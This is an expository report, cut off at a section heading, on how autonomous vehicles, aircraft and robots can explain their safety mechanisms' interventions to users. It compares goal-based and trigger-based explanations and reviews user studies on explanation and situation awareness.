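# Explaining the Safety Interventions of Autonomous Systems to Their Users

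## What is a safety mechanism, and what is there to explain when it acts?

A safety mechanism is a part of an automated machine that checks what the rest of the machine is about to do and overrides it to prevent harm. Cars, aircraft, drones and factory robots have them. Engineers usually keep the safety mechanism separate from the task controller, which pursues the assigned goal, such as driving to a destination or carrying a crate across a warehouse. The task controller may be conventional software, a neural network or a human operator. An intervention occurs when the safety mechanism changes, blocks or replaces what the task controller would have done. An intervention, such as a hard stop on a road that looks clear, often surprises people who ride in these machines or work beside them, and they want to know why it happened.

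Names for this arrangement include "run time assurance" and "safety filter". *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the safety mechanism as a function that takes the machine's current state and the task controller's proposed command, and outputs the command that reaches the motors. The output must respect the safety constraints and otherwise stay as close as possible to the proposed command. Most of the time the two commands are identical and nobody notices the mechanism. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (Borquez and Fisac, 2026) divides the mechanism into a monitor that scores each proposed command for safety, a fallback policy that can keep the machine safe, and an intervention scheme that determines how much the fallback changes the proposed command.

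Engineers separate the safety mechanism from the task controller because this makes safety easier to prove. Nobody can readily verify a large neural network against an aviation standard, but a small mechanism that only has to prevent collisions is easier to verify. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verifying the mechanism gets no harder as the task controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the verification after every update to the controller. The drawback is that the mechanism has no information about how the task controller works or what its goal is. A car's emergency brake responds in the same way whether the car is going to a hospital or a supermarket. The goal of the journey therefore generally does not explain an intervention.

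Safety interventions often seem to come out of nowhere because the mechanism has to act before anything has gone wrong. A car heading straight for a wall at speed v, with maximum braking deceleration a, needs v²/2a metres to stop. If the wall is at distance d, the car can avoid it only while v² ≤ 2ad. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the constraint set (all the states in which the car has not hit the wall) from the safe set (the states from which it can still avoid doing so). A car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set but not in the safe set. A mechanism that waited for a visible violation would act too late to prevent the crash, so it has to intervene at the edge of the safe set.

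### One intervention from start to finish

In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft went into a dive at more than 400 knots. It carried the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which Hobbs and colleagues use as their running example. The task controller here was the pilot.

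Auto GCAS begins by sensing, combining data on the aircraft's motion with a stored map of terrain elevation. It then predicts the path the aircraft would fly if a recovery began at that instant, which is quite different from the path of the dive. The trigger condition is the test on sensed or predicted quantities that, when met, makes a safety mechanism act. Here it is met when the projected recovery path, with a safety buffer, touches the terrain. The override is a single fixed manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull-up, chosen partly because it resembles what pilots learn to do.

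An override has to lead to a fallback state, a condition in which the machine can safely remain. A car can stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay in the air, so its fallback may be climbing away from the ground or circling. The F-16 recovered less than 3,000 feet above the desert.

The last stage of an intervention is the return to the task. Auto GCAS ends its manoeuvre once the aircraft will clear the terrain, and notifies the pilot when the manoeuvre starts and ends. Hobbs and colleagues call a design "unlatched" if it returns control as soon as the trigger condition lapses, and "latched" if it keeps control until a separate release condition is met, such as a fixed time or a human reset. An unlatched mechanism may switch rapidly back and forth between task and override. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other embodied systems, therefore includes rules for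 returning control without excessive switching in its requirements for a safe design. With a latched mechanism, the trigger condition explains why the system started braking but not why it is still braking.

Some overrides take only partial control. In an example from Borquez and Fisac, a car nearing an obstacle blends the task controller's command with a braking command once the stopping margin falls below a threshold. The person on board may notice only that the car feels sluggish and never suspect that a safety mechanism is acting.

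### The kinds of mechanism a user meets

The forms that recur in the literature on explanation are these.

- Automatic emergency braking senses a vehicle or pedestrian ahead, judges from distance and closing speed that a crash may be imminent, and warns the driver. It then brakes if the driver has not, or adds force if the driver has braked too gently. The US rule on it, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), set a deadline of September 2029 for most new light vehicles; the agency has since proposed September 2031, as Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, reported.
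- Ground and air collision avoidance systems fly an aircraft out of danger. Auto GCAS has one escape manoeuvre against the ground, while its counterpart for other aircraft, Auto ACAS, selects among nine.
- A robot's protective stop halts the machine when a person or object comes too close. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) classes the safety-rated stop with mechanical interlocks and enforced speed or force limits, as barriers that work without relying on the robot's learned controller.
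- A takeover request is a demand by an automated vehicle that the human resume driving. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, put the whole episode, from the request to the human's own manoeuvre, at usually a few seconds.
- A minimal risk manoeuvre brings a vehicle that cannot safely continue to a stable condition. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives a stop on the road shoulder as its example.
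- A shield lets a learned controller choose only among permitted actions, which engineers compute from a model and a safety rule. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, describe the technique as preventing particular actions from being executed.

A shield may produce no event for the user to notice. A robot might just never go near the stairs, for example. The user then has to ask why something didn't happen, and Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, put such questions in a separate category. In their example, a rover patrols a nuclear waste store, and an inspector asks why it can't go to a certain waypoint. The software tests the instruction internally and reports that the waypoint is closer to a storage drum than the rules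 allow. The inspector learns about the safety rule without anyone putting the rover in danger.

### Five things one could say about the same braking

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) when its sensors detect a stationary object 20 metres ahead. Its safety mechanism brakes whenever the time to collision, which is distance divided by closing speed, is below 1.5 seconds. Here it is 20/15 = 1.33 seconds, so the mechanism brakes. If the object had been 30 metres away, the time to collision would have been 2.0 seconds and the mechanism would not have braked.

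| Type | What it gives | Wording for this car |
|---|---|---|
| Description | What is happening, with no reason | "The car is braking." |
| Teleological explanation | The purpose or goal | "The car is braking in order to avoid hitting the object ahead." |
| Mechanistic explanation | The preceding conditions and how the system responds to them | "The car braked because it was 1.33 seconds from a collision, and it brakes below 1.5 seconds." |
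| Contrastive explanation | Why this happened rather than a stated alternative | "The car braked rather than keeping its speed because it keeps its speed only at 1.5 seconds or more, and it had 1.33." |
| Counterfactual explanation | What would have happened had some condition been different | "Had the object been 30 metres away, the car would not have braked at that moment." |

Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, define an explanation as information, presented intelligibly, that serves as a reason or part of a reason for an outcome. The description in the top row does not meet that definition, and they classify the question "what are you doing?" as non-causal. They classify "why" questions as factual, "why not" questions as contrastive and "what if" questions as counterfactual. Their scheme does not distinguish between two answers to a plain "why",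 the mechanism's purpose and its trigger condition, although this is the distinction that matters most for safety mechanisms.

The two answers carry different information. Only the time to collision distinguishes the case at 20 metres, where the car braked, from the case at 30 metres, where it did not, because the purpose of not hitting things applied at both distances. Whether people still like to hear about purposes is a separate, empirical question.

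A contrastive explanation depends on the alternative that the questioner has in mind, which engineers call the foil. The answer to "Why did it brake rather than keep going?" involves the 1.5-second threshold, while the answer to "Why did it brake rather than swerve?" may be that this mechanism doesn't control the steering. In an example from Luckcuck and colleagues, a rover abandons Waypoint B for Waypoint C, and its operator asks why it went to C instead of B. The sample answer combines a condition, that the sensors report an obstacle on the way to B, with a rule against collisions, as real explanations often do.

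Counterfactuals have to be worded and chosen carefully. The statement in the table is true only because it includes the words "at that moment". If the object had been 30 metres away and nobody had touched the controls, the car would have covered 7.5 metres in the next half second, reached the threshold at 22.5 metres, and braked. Many other counterfactuals are also true. At 20 metres the threshold speed is 13.3 metres per second, so "had you been driving at 13, it would not have braked yet" is just as accurate, and it names something the driver could have changed.

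Any of these can be unfaithful. A faithful explanation cites what produced the intervention. If a parked van and a pedestrian were both ahead and the van triggered the brakes, the explanation "There was a pedestrian" would be unfaithful, even though it would be true, relevant and reassuring.

### Right, wrong and in between

An activation is correct when the mechanism acted on a real danger. It is false when the mechanism acted although the danger it guards against was absent, as when the object at 20 metres turns out to be a plastic bag. It is missed when the danger was real but the mechanism did not act. The user sees no sign of a missed activation until the harm occurs, so a user who wants an explanation will ask, "why didn't it brake?"

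Designers balance false activations against missed ones, and the balance they choose depends on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS with lift doors. An unnecessary pull-up by Auto GCAS can ruin a mission, and the tolerable rate of false activations is very low. With lift doors, failing to detect a person is the worse mistake, and a needless reopening does little harm. The UN emergency-braking regulation for buses and heavy goods vehicles includes a warning against false braking so frequent that it would "encourage the driver to switch the system off".

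Some interventions don't fit neatly into the three-way sorting. Many safety mechanisms, including Auto GCAS, test whether an escape is still available, not whether the present course will end in a crash. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a mechanism may override the task controller even when carrying on would have been safe. For example, a delivery robot's planned path might curve clear of a wall, while its only fallback is to brake in a straight line. If it will soon lack the room to brake that way, it stops, even though nothing has malfunctioned and the planned path would have avoided the wall. "It stopped to avoid hitting the wall" is therefore misleading. The robot stopped because it was about to lose its guaranteed way out, which is harder to explain to somebody waiting for a parcel.

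An activation may also be correct but early. Engineers developing Auto GCAS counted a recovery as nuisance-free only if it began after an alert pilot would have acted. If the aircraft pulls up just before the pilot was going to, the pilot has reason to be annoyed, even though the system correctly detected the danger of hitting the ground.

The mechanism's own assumptions also need explaining. Borquez and Fisac stress that a safety filter's guarantee holds only where its model of the world is accurate, and that the filter keeps acting without a guarantee where the model is wrong. If the model assumes dry asphalt, a car on a wet road may brake exactly when its trigger condition is met and still slide into the obstacle. The start of braking looks the same to the driver on a wet road as on a dry one.

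### Who is asking

Explanations go to people in different positions, and the differences that matter most concern what each person can still do about the intervention.

A driver who may have to act has very little time, and an explanation given during the braking can affect the outcome. Under the same UN regulation, the driver of a lorry or bus can override the system at any moment by a conscious action such as steering or pressing the accelerator hard. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest that a less detailed explanation may be appropriate in an emergency, because listening to a longer one takes time the driver could use to avert the danger.

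A supervisor who may overrule the mechanism is usually outside the machine, sometimes at a distance. Hobbs and colleagues mention that a supervisor might turn the mechanism off, change its sensitivity or start the recovery by hand. This person most needs to know whether the activation was false, so Luckcuck and colleagues propose that the rover send its operator a picture of the supposed obstacle along with the explanation in words.

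Passengers can do little. Omeiza and colleagues define them as people in the vehicle with no responsibility for driving, and call someone who may have to take part in driving an auxiliary driver. A takeover request can move a person from one role to the other within seconds, as when someone reading email has to start driving. Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze (2024), in *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, expect that in a vehicle that never needs a human driver, openness about how the system works will serve trust and comfort more than safety.

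The last group is co-workers and bystanders, such as a technician beside a robot arm or a cyclist next to a car that has just stopped suddenly. They often have no screen to consult and may know nothing about the machine. They can move, but whether they should depends on what the machine will do next.

### Explanation, transparency and justification

Transparency and explanation are often used interchangeably, but this report distinguishes them. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues describe transparency as the degree to which a system's operations are observable and predictable, and explanation as one means of promoting it. A dashboard that displays every detected object, with its distance and time to collision, makes a car that brakes automatically more transparent. An explanation identifies the particular condition that made the car brake, which a patient driver could otherwise work out from the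 display. Transparency can also be provided well before an intervention. For example, pilots learn about Auto GCAS in training and then see its indications on the head-up display.

Justifying an act means showing that it was right, and an explanation can be complete and faithful without doing that. In the plastic bag example, "The car braked because it was 1.33 seconds from a collision with a detected object" correctly explains why the car braked, but braking hard for a bag was still a mistake. Conversely, a passenger who sees a child run out from behind the bag may be satisfied that the car was right to stop without knowing what made it stop.

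Even with a solid object in the road, someone might ask why the threshold is 1.5 seconds. A car travelling at v metres per second that starts braking exactly at that threshold has 1.5v metres to stop, so it must decelerate at v/3 metres per second squared. At 15 metres per second, that is 5 metres per second squared, which is firm braking but well within a car's ability on a dry road. At 30 metres per second, it is 10, about the limit of good tyres on dry asphalt. The mechanistic explanation would have the same form and threshold at both speeds, but it would be a much weaker defence of the design at the higher speed.

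Some justifications rest on priorities that no sensor reading could reveal. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the requirements for Auto GCAS were, in order of precedence, to do no harm, not to interfere with the pilot, and to prevent collisions. As part of not interfering, the system must not activate during landings. If a pilot asks why it stayed silent on the approach, a correct explanation is simply that landing disables it. Whether landing should disable it depends on how much protection is worth giving up to keep the system from taking the controls near a runway, and a justification has to defend that choice.

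## Does explaining the system's goals explain why its safety mechanism acted?

People readily explain a machine's behaviour by its goals, and they like to receive such explanations. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) measured this preference for ordinary driving decisions. When a separate safety mechanism overrides the task controller, however, the goal of the journey did not cause the override. The mechanism's own purpose is the same on every occasion, so it can't explain why the mechanism acted at that moment. This reasoning doesn't apply where engineers have built safety into the task controller as one of several objectives.

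### What people wrote and what other people preferred

The experiment used 14 animated driving scenes, each 5 to 15 seconds long and seen from above, with one car in blue. In one scene, the blue car overtakes a slow driver who is probably looking for a parking space. In another, it approaches a crossing hidden behind a building. Fifty-four people each watched seven scenes, knowing the blue car's destination, and wrote about each one in four "explanatory modes". They described the car's actions (descriptive), explained why it took those actions rather than others to reach its goal (teleological), explained how the scene had influenced it (mechanistic), and described changes to the scene that would make it act differently (counterfactual).

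A second group of 382 people rated the 986 usable explanations from the last three modes. Each rater saw one scene, without learning the destination, and judged 13 explanations of it. They gave each explanation separate scores for how much it concerned the car's goals, desires or intentions; other road users; and the road layout or traffic laws. They also scored how satisfying, complete and detailed it was. Those last three scores were so closely correlated that the researchers averaged them into one measure of quality.

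Perceived purpose, the score for goals, desires or intentions, was the best predictor of explanation quality. The researchers checked this by removing one predictor at a time from their statistical model and measuring how much worse it fitted, on an index where lower is better. The index was 14,262 without perceived purpose, 14,139 without road layout and 14,108 without other road users. Perceived purpose also best predicted whether raters thought an explanation helped them judge when to trust the car. Telling half the writers that the blue car drove itself changed neither how good their explanations seemed nor how much purpose raters saw in them.

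The experiment supports including a purpose in an explanation, but it gives no reason to leave out the cause. Explanations that people wrote for the mechanistic prompt beat the counterfactual ones by about as much as the teleological ones did (coefficients of 0.10 and 0.09). Nearly three quarters of the 986 explanations also mixed at least two modes. A typical one might mention both the pedestrians on the crossing and the car's aim of letting them pass.

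The main limitation here is that the scenes show driving decisions but do not identify any override by a separate mechanism. The closest case is the eleventh scene, in which a ball rolls out from behind a truck, the blue car brakes sharply, and a child appears. The writers had no way to tell whether the braking came from a cautious planner or from an emergency brake that overrode a careless one.

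The rating question also did not distinguish between purposes, so reaching the destination and sparing the child counted equally. Some published examples suggest that people do not value them equally. For the scene with the hidden crossing, an explanation that cited traffic law and the pedestrians' safety scored 4.8 out of 5, one about staying on the main road scored 3.33, and "It just followed the directions" scored 2.06. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate good and bad explanations, so they are weak evidence at most.

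Gyevnar and colleagues also note that they measured people's opinions of explanations, and they leave open whether explaining a car's purposes helps people predict what it will do. Earlier experiments, including one by Celar and Byrne in 2023, found that people were more satisfied with counterfactual explanations than with mechanistic ones, and that counterfactuals made them better at predicting the system. Those experiments used very simple systems, such as a program that decides whether a driver is over the alcohol limit. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that people start thinking in terms of goals once a system is complex enough to seem like an agent. A brake that activates when a collision is less than 1.5 seconds away is arguably much more like the alcohol program than like a driver choosing a gap at a roundabout. If so, the preference for explanations based on purposes may not carry over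 to safety mechanisms, even in a complicated car.

### A purpose that is true every time

The car in the earlier braking example braked because it was 1.33 seconds from a collision, below its threshold of 1.5 seconds. "It brakes to prevent collisions" is true of that activation, but also of every other one, including any false ones. The mechanism had the same purpose when it wasn't braking, so that purpose can't explain why it braked when it did. A passenger who asks why the car braked usually wants to know what was different about that moment.

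Gyevnar and colleagues rightly value purposes because they hold up when circumstances change. Somebody who intends to drive home will take another road if the usual one is closed, so an observer who knows the intention can predict the destination without knowing anything about the roads. But the same stability makes a purpose unhelpful for predicting when a threshold will be crossed, since that depends entirely on the circumstances.

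The goal of the journey explains the safety mechanism's action even less, since the mechanism acts without any information about that goal. "The car was taking you to the airport" explains why the car was on this road, but not why it braked. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of safety methods for systems that plan with a learned model of their surroundings, likewise describes one layer that selects the plan and another that independently determines which commands may be executed.

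An example shows what can go wrong when software explains behaviour by goals alone. In *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025) analysed 830 short recordings of a car driving in cities. They simplified each recording into a sequence of states and actions, and gave their software a list of goals the car might have, such as keeping its lane, changing lane or letting a pedestrian cross. For each state, the software calculated how likely the car was to fulfil each goal. To answer "why did you do this?", it looked for a goal that the action made the car more likely to fulfil.

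In one recording, the car was finishing a lane change when another vehicle cut in without signalling, and the car braked almost to a halt. The software's explanation was that braking furthered a lane change to the left, based on a 0.2 probability of raising that intention by only 0.008. The corresponding increase for accelerating to the right, which the car did not do, was 0.411. The car had clearly braked to avoid a crash, but the list of goals did not include this. Montese and colleagues recognise the problem and propose adding obstacle avoidance and emergency braking to the list.

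Adding emergency braking as a goal would probably improve the answer. In this method, each goal consists of a set of states in which it applies and a set of actions that fulfil it. For example, letting a pedestrian cross applies when there is a crosswalk and a pedestrian ahead, and the car fulfils it by braking or stopping. To add emergency braking, an engineer would have to specify the states that call for it, which amounts to writing down a trigger condition. The answer would still use the word "goal", but the explanation would come from that condition.

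An explanation based on the system's goals would also be a guess. In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) present a method for systems whose inner workings are hidden. It uses only observations of behaviour, and they warn that attributing intentions to such systems can be dangerous. A separate safety mechanism adds to the difficulty because an outside observer sees the command that reached the brakes but not the one the task controller proposed. The method therefore treats the output of two components as the behaviour of one agent with one set of intentions.

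### What a purpose is still good for

One could reasonably reply that users who know a mechanism's purpose can work out what it will not do, even if the purpose does not explain a particular activation. We can test this by imagining two drivers of the braking car. One knows only that the mechanism is there to avoid hitting objects ahead, and the other knows only that it brakes when a collision is less than 1.5 seconds away. The table shows what each could reasonably conclude.

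| Situation | Driver who knows the purpose | Driver who knows the trigger condition |
|---|---|---|
| Object 30 metres ahead at 15 metres per second | Can't tell whether the car will brake now | Knows it will not brake yet, at 2.0 seconds |
| Lorry one second from hitting the car from behind | Expects no braking | May expect braking, wrongly |
| Car drifts off an empty road | Expects no help | Probably expects no help |
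| Car brakes for a plastic bag | Recognises a mistake | Sees the rule working as stated |

The reply is partly right. The driver who knows the purpose can interpret the rule sensibly in the lorry case, where braking would make matters worse, and has a standard for judging the plastic bag case. But only the trigger condition settles the first case, which is most like the question people ask after an intervention.

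A mechanism's purpose is a less reliable guide to what it will not do than the reply implies. A pilot who knows only that the F-16's Auto GCAS exists to prevent crashes into the ground might expect it to act whenever such a crash is near. But under the requirements listed by Hobbs and colleagues, it must not start a recovery during aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, when its nose is too high relative to its path through the air, or when a supporting subsystem has failed. A pilot who also knew that doing no harm and not interfering rank above preventing collisions could guess some of these exceptions.

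Two mechanisms can also share a purpose but act on different occasions. *Certified Control* (2021), a proposal for safety monitors that engineers can verify, compares ordinary automatic emergency braking with a design called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The first uses radar and applies the brakes when the vehicle ahead gets too close. The second uses the car's full perception system to identify and locate other cars and pedestrians. Both are meant to prevent collisions, but a driver who switched from one to the other could not tell from that shared purpose which hazards each can detect.

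Designers also can't count on users to work out a system's purpose from details of its mechanism. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) tested whether 100 people could identify the goal of a game-playing program from different kinds of explanation. People chose the right goal 53.0% of the time when the explanation relied on similar examples from a dataset. With another kind, called SARFA, the most popular answer was wrong for every goal. For example, people mistook a program trying to lose a life for one trying to eat dots. Designers should therefore explain both the purpose and the cause to users who need both.

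### When safety is one cost among several

Some autonomous systems have no separate safety mechanism. Their planner scores each possible course of action on a combination of safety, speed, comfort and other goals, and selects the one with the best score. A goal-based explanation is much more informative for these systems, because their choices depend on a trade-off between safety and the task.

*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) presents explanations for a planner of this kind. Its example is an indoor robot that has to reach a destination quickly, avoid bumping into things, and avoid intruding on people in private areas. The robot adds up the expected cost of each, weighted by importance. To explain a route, the software finds another good route that does better on one of these concerns, then uses a fixed template to state what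 the robot would gain and lose by taking it and that the gain is not worth the loss. In one case, the robot rejects a route that is five minutes shorter because the expected number of collisions would be 0.4 higher. In an experiment, these explanations significantly improved people's ability to judge whether the robot's choice matched a given set of priorities, and their confidence in that judgement.

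*Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) applies a related method to ships. Its collision avoidance system proposes a manoeuvre, and a human supervisor either approves it or takes control. The system generates candidate routes by changing the ship's speed and course, predicts what would happen on each, and calculates seven costs. One is the risk of collision with other vessels, two concern the international rules for preventing collisions at sea, and four are penalties for departing from the autopilot's speed and course and for changing the ship's previous speed and course. The system adds up the costs for each route and proposes the route with the lowest total.

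The explanation compares this route, which the researchers call the fact, with an alternative, the foil. One foil is simply the original route. For the other, the researchers pick a characteristic a navigator might have in mind, such as a turn to port (left), and the software finds the cheapest candidate that has it. The software then does three things:

1. It finds the costs on which the proposed route is better than the foil. If f(fact) and f(foil) are the values of one cost on the two routes, these are the costs for which f(fact) < f(foil).
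2. From these it selects the cost with the largest difference, f(foil) − f(fact).
3. It translates that cost into something a navigator can use, such as the distance at which the ships would pass or the number of the rule concerned, and inserts it into a sentence.

Suppose a ship meets another vessel head-on and the system proposes a turn to starboard (right). The numbers below are invented and leave out costs that are the same for all three routes.

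| Cost | Turn to starboard (proposed) | Keep to original route | Turn to port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 10 | 60 | 12 |
| Breach of collision rules | 0 | 10 | 40 |
| Departure from planned course | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Change from previous course | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| **Total** | **30** | **70** | **72** |

The turn to starboard is better than the original route by 50 on collision risk and by 10 on the rules. The software therefore selects collision risk for its explanation, and the supervisor might read that the turn increases the passing distance from 60 to 400 metres. Compared with a turn to port, the turn to starboard is better by only 2 on collision risk but by 40 on the rules, so the explanation instead cites the rule that ships meeting head-on should both turn to starboard. Both explanations of this same manoeuvre are faithful, because they come from the costs that determined the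 choice.

The method never tells the supervisor what the ship gives up, because its first step keeps only the costs on which the proposed route is better. In the example, turning to starboard costs 20 more than the original route on the two course penalties, which Sukkerd and colleagues' wording would have included. The largest difference is also not necessarily the one that decided the choice of route. In the table it is, since without the collision cost the original route would have the lower total, 10 against 20. But if the breach of the rules on the original route had cost 30 instead of 10, the turn would have had the lower total even without any difference in collision risk, and the software would still have cited collision risk alone.

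Jose and colleagues tested the explanations with four experienced deck officers. Each watched videos of four encounters, two with a single vessel and two with several, which they could pause and rewind, and accepted or declined the proposed manoeuvre. The officers rated the explanations as useful for supervising the system and understanding its reasoning, and liked having an alternative to compare. They were less sure that they had enough information to decide, and their answers suggested that the explanations added to their workload. One officer paid little attention to the explanation in the first, simple encounter because the displayed path was enough. Another thought explanations could speed up reactions when several ships were involved.

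All four officers accepted the proposals in both single-vessel encounters. In the third encounter, with two vessels approaching head-on, three declined. They wanted to contact the other ships and choose a manoeuvre that broke one of the collision rules. This disagreement is useful because the officers could see an alternative and had reasons to weigh it differently from the software. The fourth officer accepted the manoeuvre, and one participant said the comparison had helped in accepting it.

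The study had four participants, which is enough to find problems with a design but too few to measure its effect. Every encounter included explanations, so the study can't show what the officers would have decided without them. The researchers also warn that the favourable ratings may partly reflect the novelty of the display.

### When safety overrides the task

If an emergency brake is a hard override, it is false to explain its action as a trade-off between goals. A car might display, "I could have kept my speed and arrived four seconds sooner, but the time saved was not worth the risk of a crash." This sounds considerate and would probably do well in a survey, but the braking mechanism never calculated the four seconds, so it never compared them with the risk of a crash.

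A passenger who mistakenly believes the car weighed time against risk might expect it to keep going next time if the journey is more urgent, such as in a medical emergency. That expectation would be correct for Sukkerd and colleagues' robot, which would take the shorter route with more collisions if travel time had a large enough weight. With a hard override, greater urgency would not have changed the outcome, unless the driver has some way of overruling the mechanism.

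Engineers made the trade-off earlier, when they chose 1.5 seconds instead of 1 or 2. Users sometimes make one too. With Auto GCAS, pilots can switch from the normal setting to a "min" setting, which has smaller safety buffers and gives them more freedom to fly low but less protection. As the aircraft descends, the system applies these choices without reassessing the trade-off.

Many safety mechanisms use the task controller's request to choose among safe commands, which can look like trading safety against the task. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* describes filters that express safety as a single number and allow only commands that keep it at zero or above. Suppose the task controller requests no braking, but keeping the number at zero or above requires a deceleration of at least 4 metres per second squared. A filter that stays as close as possible to the requested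 command will brake at exactly 4. The safety limit alone explains why the filter braked. The request explains why it braked at 4 rather than 7, because 4 was the closest safe value to what the controller requested. A faithful explanation has to separate why the system braked from why it braked by that amount.

The two designs are not always clearly distinct. According to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), most existing filters intervene in a binary way, changing the command only when the safety margin is too small. The paper proposes a smoother combination of the two controllers. A weighted planner can also come close to a hard override. If it assigns a penalty of a million to a collision and one to a minute's delay, it does weigh the two, but no realistic delay would change its choice. The explanation should mention the trade-off if a plausible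 change to the task, such as a tighter deadline, would have changed what the machine did. Otherwise, mentioning a trade-off will mislead the user, however the software is built.

### Agents that really do have goals

Explaining a system's actions by its goals should work best when the software explicitly represents those goals, as belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents do. These programs store beliefs about their surroundings and goals to pursue, and they choose among plans whose conditions are currently met. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) compared two ways of explaining what such agents do.

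A full explanation lists the goals, beliefs and preferences that led to an action. In Winikoff's example, an agent can get coffee from a staff kitchen, a colleague's office or a shop. It chooses the kitchen and fetches its own staff card. The full explanation of fetching the card has six parts, including the goal of getting kitchen coffee, the colleague's absence, and a preference for kitchen coffee over the shop's. Explaining why the agent fetched its own card instead of a colleague's takes only two of the six, that its own card was available and that it prefers to use its own. This explanation leaves out the goal of getting coffee because either card would have served that goal.

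Winikoff's software follows a general rule of leaving out any goal that lies behind both the action taken and the alternative. The same logic underlies the objection to explaining an emergency brake by its purpose, with two moments in place of two actions. If the question is why the car braked now and not a second ago, the purpose can't explain it, because it was present at both moments.

Winikoff ran an online experiment to test whether people benefit from the shorter answers, and analysed 104 responses. Participants read about a robot making pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone, in three situations each. One group received full explanations, another contrastive ones, and a third none. Participants given contrastive explanations trusted both machines more than those given full ones, by about half a point on a five-point scale. They were also more confident that the machine had acted correctly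 in two of the six situations, and thought they understood it better in one.

Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two situations, people who had read full explanations were significantly less confident that the machine had done the right thing than people who had read none. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations can reduce confidence. The experiment did not test whether participants could predict what the machines would do next, so it is unclear whether those who were less confident also understood the machines less.

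One of those two situations is close to a safety intervention. The drone had agreed to guide a rescuer, but its battery was low and it flew towards a charging station. The full explanation included both the low battery and the drone's goal of supporting search-and-rescue operations, though that goal if anything makes it odder that the drone left a rescuer waiting. The contrastive explanation was that the drone moved "instead of charging the battery because I was not at the charging station". This is true but almost useless to the rescuer, who would want to know why the drone was not guiding anyone. It also omitted the low battery, which corresponds to the trigger condition. Participants preferred the full explanation in this situation.

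The cause seems to be the choice of foil. Flying to the charger and charging both make sense only when the battery is low, so the software left the low battery out of the explanation as a reason common to both. If the foil had been "guiding the rescuer", the same rule should have kept it in. Winikoff gives a similar diagnosis for the other situation, in which the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula. The software explained why the robot used a spatula instead of tossing the pancake, but left out that the first side was done. Winikoff advises making sure that the foil matches what the user expected, for example by letting users state it themselves. Three of the four deck officers in Jose and colleagues' study also said they would rather choose the alternative manoeuvre than have the system choose it.

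## What do users need to know when a safety mechanism acts?

The cause of an intervention is only one of the things a user might want to know about it. Suppose a driverless shuttle stops behind a delivery van that is blocking its lane. The shuttle's software may not cross the solid line to get past, so it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre and asks a remote assistant for help. Someone on board could want any of six pieces of information:

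- **What triggered the intervention.** A van is blocking the lane.
- **What the system is doing now.** The shuttle is standing still and has contacted an assistant.
- **What the user must do.** Nothing, except stay seated.
- **How long it will last.** About four minutes.
- **What would let the task resume.** The van leaves, or the assistant approves a way round it.
- **Whether anything is broken.** No, the sensors and brakes are working.

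Users can rarely infer the others from knowing one of these. A blocked lane might mean a wait of thirty seconds or half an hour. Stopping for a van also feels much the same to a passenger as stopping because a sensor failed.

Most of the research on which of these details people want is about passengers, and it suggests that they care most about what caused the intervention and how long they will have to wait.

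### Situation awareness

The main theory of why this information matters is situation awareness, which roughly means knowing what is going on around you and what is about to happen. Mica Endsley, an engineer who studied fighter pilots, developed the standard model in the late 1980s and published it in full in 1995. Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025) summarise its three levels in *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* as perceiving the elements of the environment, comprehending the situation and projecting future states. A pilot might perceive that the altimeter reading is falling, comprehend that the aircraft is descending towards a ridge, and project that it will hit the ridge in twenty seconds.

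The shuttle's passengers can perceive without help that it has stopped. If they can't see the van, they don't comprehend why, and if they don't know about the assistant, they can't project what will happen next. The system's current action belongs mostly to the perception level, the trigger and any fault to comprehension, and the duration and the conditions for resuming to projection.

Endsley's levels of awareness don't include what the user must do, because Endsley treats deciding and acting as separate steps that awareness supports. An instruction can partly substitute for awareness when time is short. A driver who hears "brake now" can brake without knowing why, but has no way to tell if the instruction is wrong.

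Users also need to be aware of the machine itself. In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory adapted the three levels into a guide for displays. Under their guide, a display should show what a system is doing, then its reasoning, then its plans and predicted outcomes. If this approach is right, information at each level should improve users' understanding.

### Five displays for one stopped shuttle

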